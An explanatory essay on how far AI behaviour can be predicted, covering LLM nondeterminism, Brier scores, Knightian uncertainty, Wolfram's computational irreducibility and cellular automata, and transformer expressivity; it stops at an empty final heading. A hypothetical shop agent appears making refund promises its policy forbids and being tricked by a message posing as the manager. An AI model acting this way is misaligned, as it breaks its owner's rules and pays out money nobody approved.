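# How far AI behaviour can be predicted, and how people adapt to what cannot be foreseen

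## What it means to predict an AI system

The predictability of artificial intelligence (AI) is the extent to which people can know in advance what an AI system will do and what will follow from its use. Companies need to know this before they release a system, and governments need to know it before they regulate one. The study of AI predictability draws on the theory of computation, which sets hard limits on some kinds of prediction, and on statistics, economics and the history of technology, where the usual problem is how to act when the future is unknown. The field is young, and *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which tried to define it, described it as "still vastly under-explored".

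Most of the present argument concerns language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

### How a language model works

A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple calculating units joined by connections, each with a numerical strength called a weight. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers set these weights by training the model, rather than by writing rules for how it answers questions. In pre-training, they run billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong, which for a language model mostly means a bad guess at the next word. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers train the model further on examples of good answers, or reward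 it for outputs that people prefer or that a checker can confirm as correct. The result is an enormous list of numbers that no engineer chose individually. The inner workings of such models remain poorly understood, so developers learn what a model does largely by running it.

A trained model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It uses the text so far to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. The software then makes what *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) describes as a weighted random choice, adds the chosen token to the text, and repeats the process. A setting called temperature controls how strongly this choice favours the most likely tokens. At temperature zero, the software always chooses the most likely token. Many recent models also write intermediate text, called a chain of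 thought, before the answer. They generate this text in the same way as the answer.

Suppose an online shop selling kitchen equipment uses a language model for customer service. As a chatbot, the model replies to customers' messages and staff deal with the rest, so its mistakes are confined to what it writes. As an agent, the same model has tools and surrounding software (called scaffolding) that let it look up orders, issue refunds and write to the courier, working through many steps with little human oversight. It may pay out money by mistake before anyone reads about it, and its next step will build on that mistake.

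### Five things one might predict

The shop's owner might want to know the exact words the agent will write to one customer on Tuesday morning. These can be hard to predict even at temperature zero, where the software makes no random draw. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, reports a test in which a large open model was sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

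The texts differed because computers round numbers, so the order of additions can change the result. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it returns 0, but if it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ before adding 0.1, it returns 0.1. A server handles many people's requests in batches, and the batch size, which depends on how busy the server is, affects the order of the additions. When two tokens are nearly tied, a rounding difference is enough to change which one the model picks, and all the text that follows can change too. When Thinking Machines Lab substituted routines that add in the same order whatever the load, all 1,000 texts came out identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, the fixed-order version took 42 seconds instead of the usual 26. Commercial services have mostly not adopted the fixed-order version, and *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in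 language models, reports that hosted services do not guarantee identical output. The remaining variation matters most for models with a long chain of thought, where, according to *M-GATE* (2026), an early divergence has more room to compound.

For most purposes the owner needs to predict a rate, such as how often the agent promises a refund that the shop's policy forbids, rather than the agent's exact words. If staff read 1,000 conversations picked at random and find 20 such promises, the rate is about 2%, plus or minus 0.9 percentage points. The owner can use that as a forecast for next month if the model stays the same and next month's customers resemble last month's. The Feynman texts show how much harder it can be to predict exact wording than content. The most common version appeared 78 times, so the best possible guess at the whole text was right less than 8% of the time, while the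 guess that it would mention Queens was right more than 99% of the time.

Making a model's output deterministic can make an estimate of how often it gives each answer less accurate. At temperature zero, a model that favours one answer by 60 to 40 gives that answer every time, so repeated sampling doesn't reveal the other answer's 40% share. *GYROval* cites a true-or-false test case in which lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 moved the expected result from 2/3 to 3/4 and tripled the variance of the estimate.

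Predicting an AI system can also mean predicting the abilities of a model that does not exist yet. The shop signs a two-year contract, during which its supplier will replace the model. Staff may want to know whether the new model will be able to settle a dispute with a courier in Polish, or talk customers into purchases they do not want. They cannot sample its conversations yet, so they have only the record of earlier models, and Bengio and colleagues warn that new capabilities sometimes "emerge unpredictably".

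An agent's actions in a live environment are harder to predict than its replies in a test. One reason is that a long task has many steps, and any of them can go differently than expected. If each step goes as expected 99% of the time, independently of the others, a fifty-step task goes entirely as expected only about 60% of the time. Another reason is that the systems and people an agent deals with may respond in ways that testing did not cover. An agent that handles refunds might receive an error that no tester had seen, or customers might learn that mentioning a lawyer gets them their money and start doing so. The rate of a behaviour that staff measured before release may therefore not hold afterwards.

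The last things to predict are the effects on society, such as what happens to people who used to answer the shop's telephones and to customers who can no longer reach a person. These effects depend on what thousands of firms and workers decide, so even a perfect forecast of the agent's behaviour would not be enough to predict them. Bengio and colleagues, who reviewed evidence published before December 2025, found that economists disagreed about how large the effect on work would be. The early data showed no change in overall employment, but some signs of weaker demand for early-career workers in occupations exposed to AI, such as writing.

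Anyone who calls AI predictable or unpredictable therefore owes an answer to the question of which target they have in mind.

### Grading a forecast

They also owe an answer about how good the prediction has to be. People speak of predictions as right or wrong, but Tabatabaei Ghomi (2022), in *Setting the Demons Loose*, argues that prediction is graded, and points to the practice of weather forecasters. Their standard measure comes from Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, a three-page paper from the US Weather Bureau. For *n* occasions with *r* possible outcomes each, the Brier score is

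$$B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{r}\left(p_{ij}-E_{ij}\right)^2$$

where *p* is the probability that the forecaster gave to outcome *j* on occasion *i*, and *E* is 1 if that outcome happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0. One who is always certain and always wrong scores 2.

Tabatabaei Ghomi compares two forecasters over ten days, all of them rainy. Both call six days correctly and four incorrectly, but they differ in confidence. The cautious one states 60% every time. Each correct day adds 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32 to her penalty and each wrong day adds 0.6² + 0.6² = 0.72, for a total of 4.8 and an average score of 0.48. The bold one states 90% every time, so each correct day adds only 0.02 but each wrong day adds 1.62, and her average is 0.66. Her overconfidence gives her a worse score than the 0.50 she would have received if she had known nothing and said 50% every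 day.

Brier wanted a score that forecasters could not improve by misstating their beliefs, and that rewarded them for distinguishing rainy days from dry ones. In his example of ten real forecasts, it rained on three days. A forecaster who gave a 30% chance of rain every day would have scored 0.42, while the actual forecasts scored 0.19 (lower is better). His formula for the best score a constant forecast can get is one minus the sum of the squared frequencies. Applied to the Feynman experiment, it shows that a forecaster who knew the frequencies and used fixed probabilities could have scored 0.016 on the birthplace, but no better than about 0.92 on the full text.

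The score barely penalises a forecaster for ignoring rare harms. In the shop example, 2% of conversations contain a forbidden promise. A manager who forecasts a 2% chance for every conversation scores 0.0392, and one who insists that it will never happen scores 0.04. The scores are nearly identical even though the second manager is wrong about what the owner most needs to know, so a good average score is weak evidence that a forecaster understands rare failures.

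Predictions differ in accuracy, time horizon and scope as well as in confidence. When the temperature turns out to be 14 degrees, a forecast of 14.5 is better than a forecast of 16. A forecaster who can predict a year ahead, or can handle deserts as well as rainforests, is better than one who cannot. No real science reaches the maximum on all these measures at once. Tabatabaei Ghomi uses this point to argue against inferring unpredictability from computational irreducibility, the property of a process whose later states nobody can find faster than by running it step by step.

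### Predictability and its neighbours

Randomness and unpredictability are different properties. Nobody can predict the next throw of a fair die, yet 6,000 throws will almost certainly produce between 900 and 1,100 sixes. A program with no randomness can also be unpredictable. The corrected server in the Feynman experiment always returned the same text, but knowing that it was deterministic was not enough to predict that text before the first run. A single run also supports only narrow predictions. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), a small commercial model at temperature zero gave distinct outputs in about 24% of exact repeats, and in 57% when the experimenters changed the prompt.

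In physics, too, a system's overall behaviour can be predictable when its details are not. Sornette and Osorio (2010) note in *Prediction* that in a chaotic system, two nearly identical starting points stay close only for a limited time, even though strict laws govern every step. Nobody can predict the paths of the roughly 10²⁵ gas molecules in an office beyond a few collisions, but the pressure on the walls follows a simple law because pressure is a coarse-grained quantity, one that averages over the molecules.

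Predicting a system is also different from explaining it. The shop's staff may know from experience that the agent does badly with customers who are returning a gift, without knowing why. An engineer may work out exactly why it sent one strange email and still be unable to predict the next one. *On Controllability of AI* (2020), which is pessimistic about the whole subject, also treats unpredictability as related to unexplainability but distinct from it. It defines unpredictability as the inability to say "precisely and consistently" which specific actions a system will take, but accepts that statistical forecasts can still beat chance.

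Being able to predict a system does not mean being able to control it, just as forecasting a hurricane does not stop it. Some control is also possible without prediction. For example, the owner can cap refunds at £50 without knowing which ones the agent will grant. *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* (2022) distinguishes predictability from reliability by observing that failure can itself be predictable. An agent that miscounts every order of more than twenty items is unreliable, but staff can plan around the error.

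*Perceived System Predictability* (2026) sets out to measure, by questionnaire, how far people feel they can predict a system. People in its preliminary interviews expected this feeling to grow with experience, but not all of them wanted as much of it as possible. One said, "If it's too predictable then I wonder what the point of having it is." The feeling may not match how accurately a person actually predicts the system, as measured by a Brier score, for example.

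### Risk, uncertainty and the unforeseen

A forecaster can justify a 2% estimate for the shop's forbidden promises because there are thousands of similar conversations to count. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty, which everyday speech tends to confuse. *Risk* is measurable because people know how outcomes are distributed across a group of instances, from calculation or from past statistics. *Uncertainty* is not measurable, usually because the situation is so nearly unique that nobody can assemble such a group. Wrongful refunds are a risk in this sense. Whether customers will still trust online shops at all once most shops have handed their service to agents is an uncertainty. People often put a percentage on it, but that percentage is an opinion because there are no similar cases to count.

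Knight did not think the line was perfectly sharp. Even true uncertainties show some regularity when people group them by almost any similarity, and someone facing a single decision acts on an estimated chance in much the same way whether or not it rests on statistics. Grouping makes the practical difference, because a firm with many cases can treat the losses as a regular cost. He added that a sensible person rarely regards a case as wholly isolated unless it puts an entire fortune or a life at stake, since later cases cannot make up for such a loss.

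His list of the things that make a decision uncertain ends with events "so revolutionary and unexpected by any one" that they hardly count as errors of judgment. That remark points to a distinction that accident reports tend to blur. An event is *unforeseen* if the people responsible did not expect it, whether or not they could have, and *unforeseeable* if nobody could have expected it with the knowledge and methods of the time. Suppose that the shop's agent refunds a stranger who typed a message posing as the manager. The owner did not foresee this but could have, because security researchers have described that trick for years and an afternoon of hostile testing would probably have found it.

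Foreseeable harms are hard to tell from unforeseeable ones in hindsight, because almost anything looks foreseeable once it has happened. A harm can fairly be called foreseeable if someone had described the danger beforehand, or if a method then in use would have exposed it at a cost a reasonable firm would bear. This affects both blame and remedy. Better testing can catch foreseeable harms, but a firm can only limit the damage from the others and recover. For this reason, theorists of technology and risk such as David Collingridge and Aaron Wildavsky studied the balance between preventing harm and recovering from it well before language models existed.

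## Computational irreducibility: the claim and its limits

The most general argument that people cannot know a system's behaviour in advance comes from the physicist Stephen Wolfram. He argues that for many systems, in nature and in computers, no forecasting method is quicker than letting the system run. He developed this idea, called computational irreducibility, in the 1980s and set it out at length in *A New Kind of Science* (2002). His main evidence came from cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change colour step by step under a fixed rule. John von Neumann and Stanislaw Ulam had introduced them in the 1940s to simulate self-reproduction in living things. Readers can run the simplest ones by hand on squared paper and so check much of what the argument depends on.

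### The 256 elementary rules

An elementary cellular automaton is a single row of cells, each either black (1) or white (0). At every step each cell takes a new colour, which depends only on its present colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible colourings, and a rule must give an outcome for each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. Wolfram numbered them by reading the eight outcomes as a binary number. In binary, 30 is 00011110, which gives the table for Rule 30:

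| Left neighbour, cell, right neighbour | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New colour of the cell | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose the first row is white except for one black cell. That cell has white neighbours on both sides (010), so it stays black. The cell to its left has the pattern 001 and the cell to its right has 100, so both turn black. All the others have 000 and stay white. The next row is therefore 111, and the same procedure gives the rows after it:

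```
step 0         1
step 1        111
step 2       11001
step 3      1101111
step 4     110010001
step 5    11011110111
```

The middle column reads 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, and however far people have continued it, they have found no repeating pattern.

Rule 158 has the same table as Rule 30 except that 111 gives 1 instead of 0. From the same starting row, its behaviour is easy to predict. Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, describe its rows exactly: every even-numbered row is the block 1110 repeated, with a single 1 at the end. Row 1,000 is therefore 500 copies of 1110 and a final 1. Computing it step by step takes about a million cell updates, while writing it directly means filling in only 2,001 cells. Zwirn and Delahaye saw no comparable shortcut for Rule 30.

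Wolfram sorted the rules into four classes by the patterns they produce. Class 1 rules lead to a uniform row, and class 2 rules to simple repeating patterns. Class 3 rules, such as Rule 30, produce patterns that look random. Class 4 rules, such as Rule 110, produce small structures that move across a regular background and interact when they meet. Israeli and Goldenfeld (2006) point out in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* that the sorting is partly a matter of judgement. A random look also does not prove that a rule has no shortcut. Rule 90, which Tabatabaei Ghomi gives as an example of class 3, has one. Under this rule, a cell turns black when exactly one of its neighbours is black, and a little algebra shows that the same relation holds over longer distances. After 1,024 steps, a cell is black if exactly one of the two cells 1,024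 places to its left and right started out black.

### Wolfram's claim

Wolfram conjectured that most rules in classes 3 and 4 are computationally irreducible. Anyone who wants the millionth row produced by such a rule must work through a million steps or do some other computation that takes equivalent effort. He meant this to apply to every possible observer, even Laplace's demon, a hypothetical intellect that knows all the laws of nature and the exact state of the universe.

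Wolfram derived the claim from his principle of computational equivalence. As Coleman quotes it in a student project at Whitman College, the principle is that almost all processes that are "not obviously simple" can count as "computations of equivalent sophistication". The standard of sophistication is the universal computer. In the 1930s Alan Turing described an idealised machine that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, following a fixed table of instructions. Some of these Turing machines are universal, meaning they can reproduce the behaviour of any other Turing machine from a description of it. A laptop would be universal too if its memory were unlimited. Tabatabaei Ghomi takes the core of the principle to be the conjecture that every process is universal unless it settles into a constant or oscillating pattern.

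The argument for irreducibility rests on the idea that a forecaster is also a kind of computer. If the system it is predicting is as powerful as any computer can be, the forecaster has no advantage over it and must do about as much work as the system does.

This inference has a gap. Universal computers can all run the same programs, but a program may still be a slow way to reach its result. For example, a laptop that simulates 1,000 rows of Rule 158 does about 500 times more work than it needs to.

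### Proof and conjecture

Mathematicians have proved only part of this. In 2004, Matthew Cook published a proof that Rule 110 is universal, meaning that it can carry out any computation given the right starting row. Finding the right row for a particular task is extremely hard, though.

Simple parts are also enough for universality. Noronha (2026), in *A repeating sequence of simple rules creates a universal computer*, assigned Rules 36, 37 and 5 to the cells of a row in rotation. Each rule on its own soon leads to a frozen or blinking pattern, so testing them separately would not reveal that together they reproduce Rule 110 exactly, using three cells for each of its cells and three steps for each of its steps. When Noronha started the combination from random rows of at least 256 cells, between 91% and 100% of the runs settled into Rule 110.

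A theorem in Zwirn and Delahaye's paper comes close to what Wolfram's claim requires. No method can make a universal Turing machine much faster across all its inputs, because such a method would speed up every computation, and some computations have a proven minimum running time. The theorem still allows shortcuts for many particular inputs. It also doesn't settle the case of Rule 110, which takes many more steps than the machines it simulates, because a shortcut might skip some of those steps.

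The rest is conjecture. Only a few automata have been proved universal, and Rule 30 is not one of them. Wolfram's extension of the claim to natural processes depends on his view that nature works like a cellular automaton, a view that Tabatabaei Ghomi considers open to objection.

Researchers do not agree on whether Rule 110 is irreducible, because they use different definitions. Israeli and Goldenfeld infer that it is irreducible because it is universal. In their 2006 paper, they treat "irreducible" as interchangeable with "undecidable", which describes yes-or-no questions that no single algorithm answers correctly in every case. Zwirn and Delahaye use a stricter definition, and in 2011 they listed Rule 110 as an open problem, along with Rule 30 and calculating the *n*th prime number.

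### A formal definition

Wolfram's informal definition is that the only way to reach row *n* is to go through all the rows before it. Zwirn and Delahaye found this too strict if taken literally. A program could compute every row with one cell wrong and correct only the last row. It would never have produced the true earlier rows, but it would not be a shortcut. The definition also has to concern general programs, which can produce row *n* for any *n*, because the fastest program for row 1,000 of Rule 30 alone is one that has the row stored and prints it.

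Under their definition, a rule is computationally irreducible if every general program must produce a close stand-in for each earlier row, in order, before reaching row *n*. A stand-in is close if a fixed routine can turn it into the true row in negligible time. If the fastest step-by-step simulation reaches row *n* in time *T*(*n*), it averages *T*(*n*)/*n* per row. The conversion time is negligible if it becomes vanishingly small compared with that average as *n* grows.

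Their main result is that if a rule is irreducible in this sense, no general program can be faster than the best step-by-step simulation by more than a constant factor. By definition, any general program for an irreducible rule produces the stand-ins along the way. If we add the routine that converts each stand-in into the true row as soon as it appears, the program becomes a step-by-step simulation and takes almost exactly as long as before. If the original program were much faster than the best simulation, this new simulation would be too, which is impossible.

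This result makes Wolfram's intuition precise, but it applies only to rules that meet the definition, and Zwirn and Delahaye had not proved that any particular rule does. The gap is easy to overlook. *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency* (2025) defines an irreducible system as one with no shortcut for almost all starting states, then proves by contradiction that such a system has no shortcut. The proof is valid, but it cannot establish whether a given system is irreducible.

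Zwirn (2013), in *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy*, refined the definition and stated two complications. First, the definition assumes that a fastest program exists. Some artificial problems have none, because for every program that solves them, another is much faster. Zwirn expects this not to happen with natural problems. Second, irreducibility may depend on how people describe a problem. He cites Reisinger and colleagues, who rewrote a game with reducible rules in an equivalent form that appeared irreducible.

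### What irreducibility rules out

Tabatabaei Ghomi argues that even if all of Wolfram's conjectures were true, irreducible systems would not be unpredictable in the sense that matters to scientists. Wolfram never specified what he meant by "as many steps of computation", so Tabatabaei Ghomi works through the possible readings to see what each would rule out.

He thinks the halting problem is closest to what Wolfram had in mind. Turing proved that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will ever stop. For universal automata, it is also undecidable whether a pattern will ever die out. No future discovery can remove this limit, but it applies only to a single method that must work in all cases. Different algorithms can still give correct answers for large families of starting rows. An all-black row, for example, is easy to predict because it turns white after one step of Rule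 110 and stays white for ever.

Irreducibility could also be a claim about computing time. Tabatabaei Ghomi's example is a population of bacteria that starts with one cell and doubles every generation, with no deaths. He compares three ways of finding its size:

- Algorithm A adds one new bacterium for each existing one. Reaching generation *n* takes 2ⁿ − 1 additions.
- Algorithm B doubles the total once per generation, which takes *n* steps.
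- Algorithm C calculates 2ⁿ directly by repeated squaring, and its number of steps grows only with the logarithm of *n*.

At generation 20 there are 1,048,576 bacteria. To reach this number, algorithm A makes 1,048,575 additions, B makes 20 doublings, and C makes about five multiplications. A and B are reducible because C gets the same result without going through every generation.

Even if C were impossible, B would not necessarily be irreducible. Computer scientists usually compare algorithms by how fast their running time grows and ignore constant factors, so one algorithm can be faster than another in the same class of efficiency. Tabatabaei Ghomi gives the example of an algorithm B′, whose running time also grows in proportion to *n* but which needs more operations than B. B always finishes first and so can predict what B′ will return. Up to generation 10, even the less efficient algorithm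 A is faster than B′. An algorithm from a less efficient class is guaranteed to be slower only when *n* is large enough, and the theory does not specify how large that is in practice.

Zwirn and Delahaye's theorem has the same limitation, because it allows speed-ups by a constant factor. If one computer runs Rule 30 a thousand times faster than another, someone can use the fast one to predict the slow one's output, whether or not the rule is irreducible. Simulation is then a good method of forecasting, but it requires a copy of the system, knowledge of its exact starting state and a way to run the copy faster than the original.

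On another reading, predicting an irreducible system is NP-hard, which roughly means that nobody knows an exact method whose running time stays manageable as the problem grows. The standard example is finding the shortest round trip through a set of towns. Tabatabaei Ghomi cites an estimate that for 100 towns, a demon using every atom in the universe as a processor would need 10⁶² centuries. That estimate is for finding the exact answer, and delivery companies manage with routes that are nearly the shortest. Approximate methods also work well for seating wedding guests and reconstructing evolutionary trees. But for some NP-hard problems, such as finding the largest group of people in a network who all know one another, computer scientists have proved that finding even a rough approximation is NP-hard.

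Tabatabaei Ghomi concludes that irreducibility rules out only predictions that cover all cases, extend over unlimited time or are perfectly precise. His account of graded prediction implies that no science meets those standards. His main targets are philosophers such as Mark Bedau, who define an emergent phenomenon as one that people can derive only by simulation. A simple formula gives the position of an ideal pendulum at any time, but there seems to be none for a ball in a pinball machine, so on Bedau's view the ball's position is emergent. Tabatabaei Ghomi replies that if prediction has to be perfect, real pendulums are unpredictable too and everything is emergent, but if it only has to be good, irreducibility does not prevent someone from predicting the ball's position.

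The argument shows that irreducibility does not by itself imply that forecasting is hopeless. It does not show that a good forecast exists for any particular system, because someone would have to find one to establish that.

### Grouping cells into blocks

Israeli and Goldenfeld (2004), in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, searched all 256 elementary rules for forecasts of this kind. Their coarse-graining replaced each block of *N* cells with a single cell, which discarded some of the detail. They then looked for a new rule that would govern the coarse cells. For every possible starting row, running the original rule for *N* steps and then grouping the cells had to give the same result as grouping first and running the new rule for one step.

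Rule 146 is their clearest success. It belongs to class 3 and looks random. A cell turns black under it only if the pattern is 111, 100 or 001. Israeli and Goldenfeld used blocks of three cells, replacing 111 with 1 and every other block with 0. The coarse cells then follow Rule 128, a class 1 rule under which a cell is black only if it and both its neighbours were black. Here is what happens to the middle block when the block on its left has one white cell:

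```
start     110 111 111
step 1     00 011 11
step 2      0 101 1
step 3        000
```

(The rows get shorter because the cells at the ends depend on neighbours outside the picture.) In coarse terms, the three blocks start as 0, 1, 1 and the middle one becomes 0, as Rule 128 requires. This works for every starting row because under Rule 146, three adjacent black cells can only come from five adjacent black cells one step earlier, those five from seven, and those seven from nine. The middle block is therefore black after three steps only if all three blocks were black at the start. A solid black stretch loses one cell at each end per step, so we can predict that a stretch of 3,000 cells will be 1,000 cells long after 1,000 steps without working out the apparently random pattern around it.

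Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse-grainings for 240 of the 256 rules, including members of all four classes. A rule counts if it has any exact description that loses some detail, however little, so the total does not by itself refute Wolfram. One successful coarse-graining of Rule 110 reduces the 64 possible blocks of six cells to 63 symbols, and the result is hardly easier to predict than the original.

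Israeli and Goldenfeld's reduction of Rule 110 to Rule 0, under which every cell turns white at once and stays white, is trivial. The block 01010 can appear in the starting row of Rule 110, but the rule never produces it. They therefore replaced 01010 with 1 and every other five-cell block with 0, so every coarse cell is 0 after the start. This forecast is correct, but it rules out only one pattern. They acknowledged this with the words "however trivial". Tabatabaei Ghomi uses the same reduction as evidence that coarse-graining removes irreducibility, but does not mention that it is trivial. Rule 146 does not provide that evidence either, because nobody had proved that it was irreducible.

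In their 2006 paper, Israeli and Goldenfeld found a better example in a universal automaton designed by Albert and Culik, which has 14 colours instead of two. They filled in the entries the designers had left open and grouped the cells in pairs. Under one resulting rule, every coarse cell keeps its colour. The coarse version shows where three kinds of lasting structure are but leaves out the more complicated activity around them. This forecast is modest, but it describes something that happens in the automaton.

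The 16 rules they could not coarse-grain were Rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, and the versions of each that swap left with right or black with white. Rule 30 is the standard example of irreducibility, but Rule 154 belongs to the simple class 2, so failure is not a reliable sign of complexity. The search may also have stopped too early. Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, extended it to blocks of seven cells, which would have taken the original brute-force method about 10²⁷ years. They found 56 new reductions from one elementary rule to another, many of them to Rule 0 or its counterpart, Rule 255. None applied to the 16 rules, and Song and Grochow knew of no way to prove that larger blocks would fail too.

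### Pockets of reducibility

Wolfram accepts that irreducible systems contain "pockets of computational reducibility". According to Israeli and Goldenfeld, he wrote in his 2002 book that many such systems have these pockets, and he described the resulting savings in computation as "superficial". He later claimed that every irreducible system has them.

Rule 30 has one along its left edge. In the rows worked out above, steps 2 and 4 begin with 1100, and steps 3 and 5 begin with 1101. The pattern grows by one cell to the left at each step, so the first four cells of a row depend only on the first four cells of the row before, and the two openings must alternate for ever. We therefore know without simulation that step 1,000,000 begins with 1100. By the same reasoning, any fixed number of cells at the left edge must eventually repeat. These forecasts are exact however far ahead they reach, but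 they don't give the colour of the middle cell.

If pockets like this count, Wolfram's concession is easy to accept but helps forecasters little, because they need a pocket that contains what people care about. Israeli and Goldenfeld ask whether the system or the observer determines the coarse description, and answer that "it is both". The system limits which groupings give a consistent rule, and the observer chooses among them.

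Their model of traffic shows what such a choice involves. Rule 184 describes cars on a single-lane road, where a black cell is a car that moves forward whenever the space in front is empty. Grouping the cells in pairs and counting the cars in each gives a coarse rule with three colours, for empty road, flowing traffic and jams. This may be all a road planner needs, but the coarse rule does not distinguish one car from another, so a driver cannot use it to work out when her own car will get through.

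A question can remain hard even when it leaves out detail. Whether a pattern will ever die out is a yes-or-no question about the whole row, yet it is undecidable for universal automata. Tabatabaei Ghomi therefore goes too far when he writes that irreducibility always disappears in a coarse-grained view. It disappears for the features that some workable grouping preserves, and the feature someone wants to predict may not be among them.

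People who forecast the behaviour of AI systems make the same kind of choice, whether or not language models are irreducible. The supplier of the kitchen shop's agent might report the share of conversations that end with a satisfied customer, which is easy to measure and fairly stable from month to month. But customers may well leave satisfied when the agent promises them a refund it isn't allowed to offer, so this figure could stay steady while the shop owner's costs rise.

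## Whether the limits of computation bind real AI models

A few months after the release of ChatGPT, Wolfram (2023), in *Will AIs Take All Our Jobs and End Human History—or Not?*, applied his idea to AI. He argued that no set of rules can guarantee that an AI will "never do anything bad". The argument runs as follows:

1. Computing systems whose behaviour is not obviously simple are all equivalent in the computations they can perform.
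2. People and their computers therefore have no advantage over such a system. In general, they can find out what it will do only by going through the same computation.
3. An AI that uses the full power of computation is a system of this kind, and its environment may be one too.
4. Nobody can therefore guarantee what the AI will do, except for particular features that happen to be predictable.

Wolfram concludes that the only systematic way to avoid surprises is to build an AI that is not computationally irreducible, which means giving up some of the power of computation. He sees similar limits in tests, because the ones an AI passes may not cover every situation, and in a written constitution for AIs, because nobody could work out all its consequences. He adds that nobody can prove that people in charge will behave well either.

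Wolfram's argument starts from his principle of computational equivalence and the doubtful inference from it to irreducibility. Even if we grant both, irreducibility does not rule out guarantees. Suppose a refund program works out the middle cell of the millionth row of Rule 30 and pays £50 if the cell is black and nothing if it is white. If Rule 30 is irreducible, finding out what the program will pay takes about a million steps of work, but we can tell without running it that it will never pay more than £50.

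Wolfram allows for predictable features like this one, so his conclusion depends on whether "doing something bad" is among them. He gives separate reasons to doubt that it is. People disagree about what is bad, and an AI that learns it from examples has to extrapolate in ways nobody can predict. A ban on misleading customers, for instance, is much harder to write down as a rule than a cap on refunds.

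Wolfram also doubted that ChatGPT was irreducible. In most neural networks, he wrote, data just "ripples once through the system", whereas a Turing machine can go back to its own results as often as it needs. He called the computation in a single pass "shallow" and said it could not show irreducibility. He suspected that ChatGPT could formally carry out any computation, because the software feeds its text back into it, but he thought it hardly ever did anything deep in practice. By his own account, the argument applied more to AIs that people might build than to ChatGPT. Computer scientists have since studied mathematically both what a single pass can compute and what feeding the text back adds.

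### What one pass can compute

Almost all large language models are transformers, a type of neural network that turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention moves information between positions in the text. For position *i*, it computes a score *s* for every position *j* that *i* can draw on, turns the scores into weights with the softmax function, and takes a weighted average of the contents *v* of those positions:

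$$\alpha_{ij}=\frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ik}}},\qquad y_i=\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,v_j$$

All positions do this at the same time, so a layer is one round of parallel work. A longer text means more work in each round but no more rounds.

Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, survey research that compares transformers with circuits, which are networks of simple gates that signals pass through once. The comparison uses a class of problems called TC⁰. A yes-or-no problem is in TC⁰ if circuits of AND, OR, NOT and majority gates can solve it with a depth that stays the same however long the input is, and with a number of gates that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. (A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1.)

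A single pass through a transformer can solve only problems in TC⁰. To prove this, researchers replace each part of a layer with a small circuit and join the circuits. The averaging in attention requires majority gates, and because the number of layers is fixed, so is the depth of the whole circuit. The proof assumes that the precision of the model's numbers grows with the logarithm of the text's length. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) shows that if the precision is fixed, as it is on real chips, a single pass is confined to the smaller class AC⁰. Circuits in AC⁰ have no majority gates and cannot determine, for inputs of every length, whether most of the input bits are 1.

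One task this might rule out is tracking five cups in a row through a list of instructions, each of which swaps two cups, and saying where every cup ends up. Computer scientists widely believe that no circuit of fixed depth can do this for lists of every length. A team could get through 1,000 swaps in ten rounds by combining neighbouring pairs of swaps, then pairs of those results, and so on. But the number of rounds grows with the length of the list, while a transformer's number of layers stays fixed. A model with dozens of layers might still cope with quite long lists.

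### What a chain of thought adds

A model that writes a chain of thought can write down the order of the cups after each swap and use it to work out the next one. Each new token takes another pass through all the layers, so a longer chain allows more serial steps. Li and colleagues tested this by training small transformers on four tasks: modular addition, a version of the cups problem, repeated squaring, and working out the output of a circuit. Addition suits parallel work, but on the other three tasks, models without a chain of thought needed a great many layers or failed altogether, while models with one succeeded once they had more than a few layers.

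Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how a transformer's power depends on the number of steps it can take before answering. The table combines their results with others in Kolaitis and Sengupta's survey, where *n* is the length of the input:

| Intermediate steps | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
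| About log *n* | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| About *n* | Anything a machine with a fixed number of internal states can do, but nothing that needs much more than *n*² time |
| Up to a fixed power of *n* | Exactly the problems in P, those an ordinary computer can solve in time that grows no faster than a power of *n* |
| Unlimited | Anything a Turing machine can compute |

The proofs for the longer chains show how a transformer can simulate a Turing machine by writing one token for each of the machine's steps. The transformer has no tape, so it reconstructs the tape's contents from the tokens it has written. It adds up the machine's past moves to find the current position, finds the most recent step when the machine was there, and reads the symbol the machine wrote at that step.

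Wolfram was right that one pass through a model is shallow and that feeding its text back in can in principle support any computation. Proofs of these points often use a simplified form of attention, although Kolaitis and Sengupta cite a 2026 proof that covers the softmax version with unlimited steps. Real models cannot take unlimited steps because they can only work with a limited length of text, such as 256,000 tokens. Merrill and Sabharwal add that even a polynomial number of passes through a large model is probably impractical.

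### When a forecaster can skip the chain

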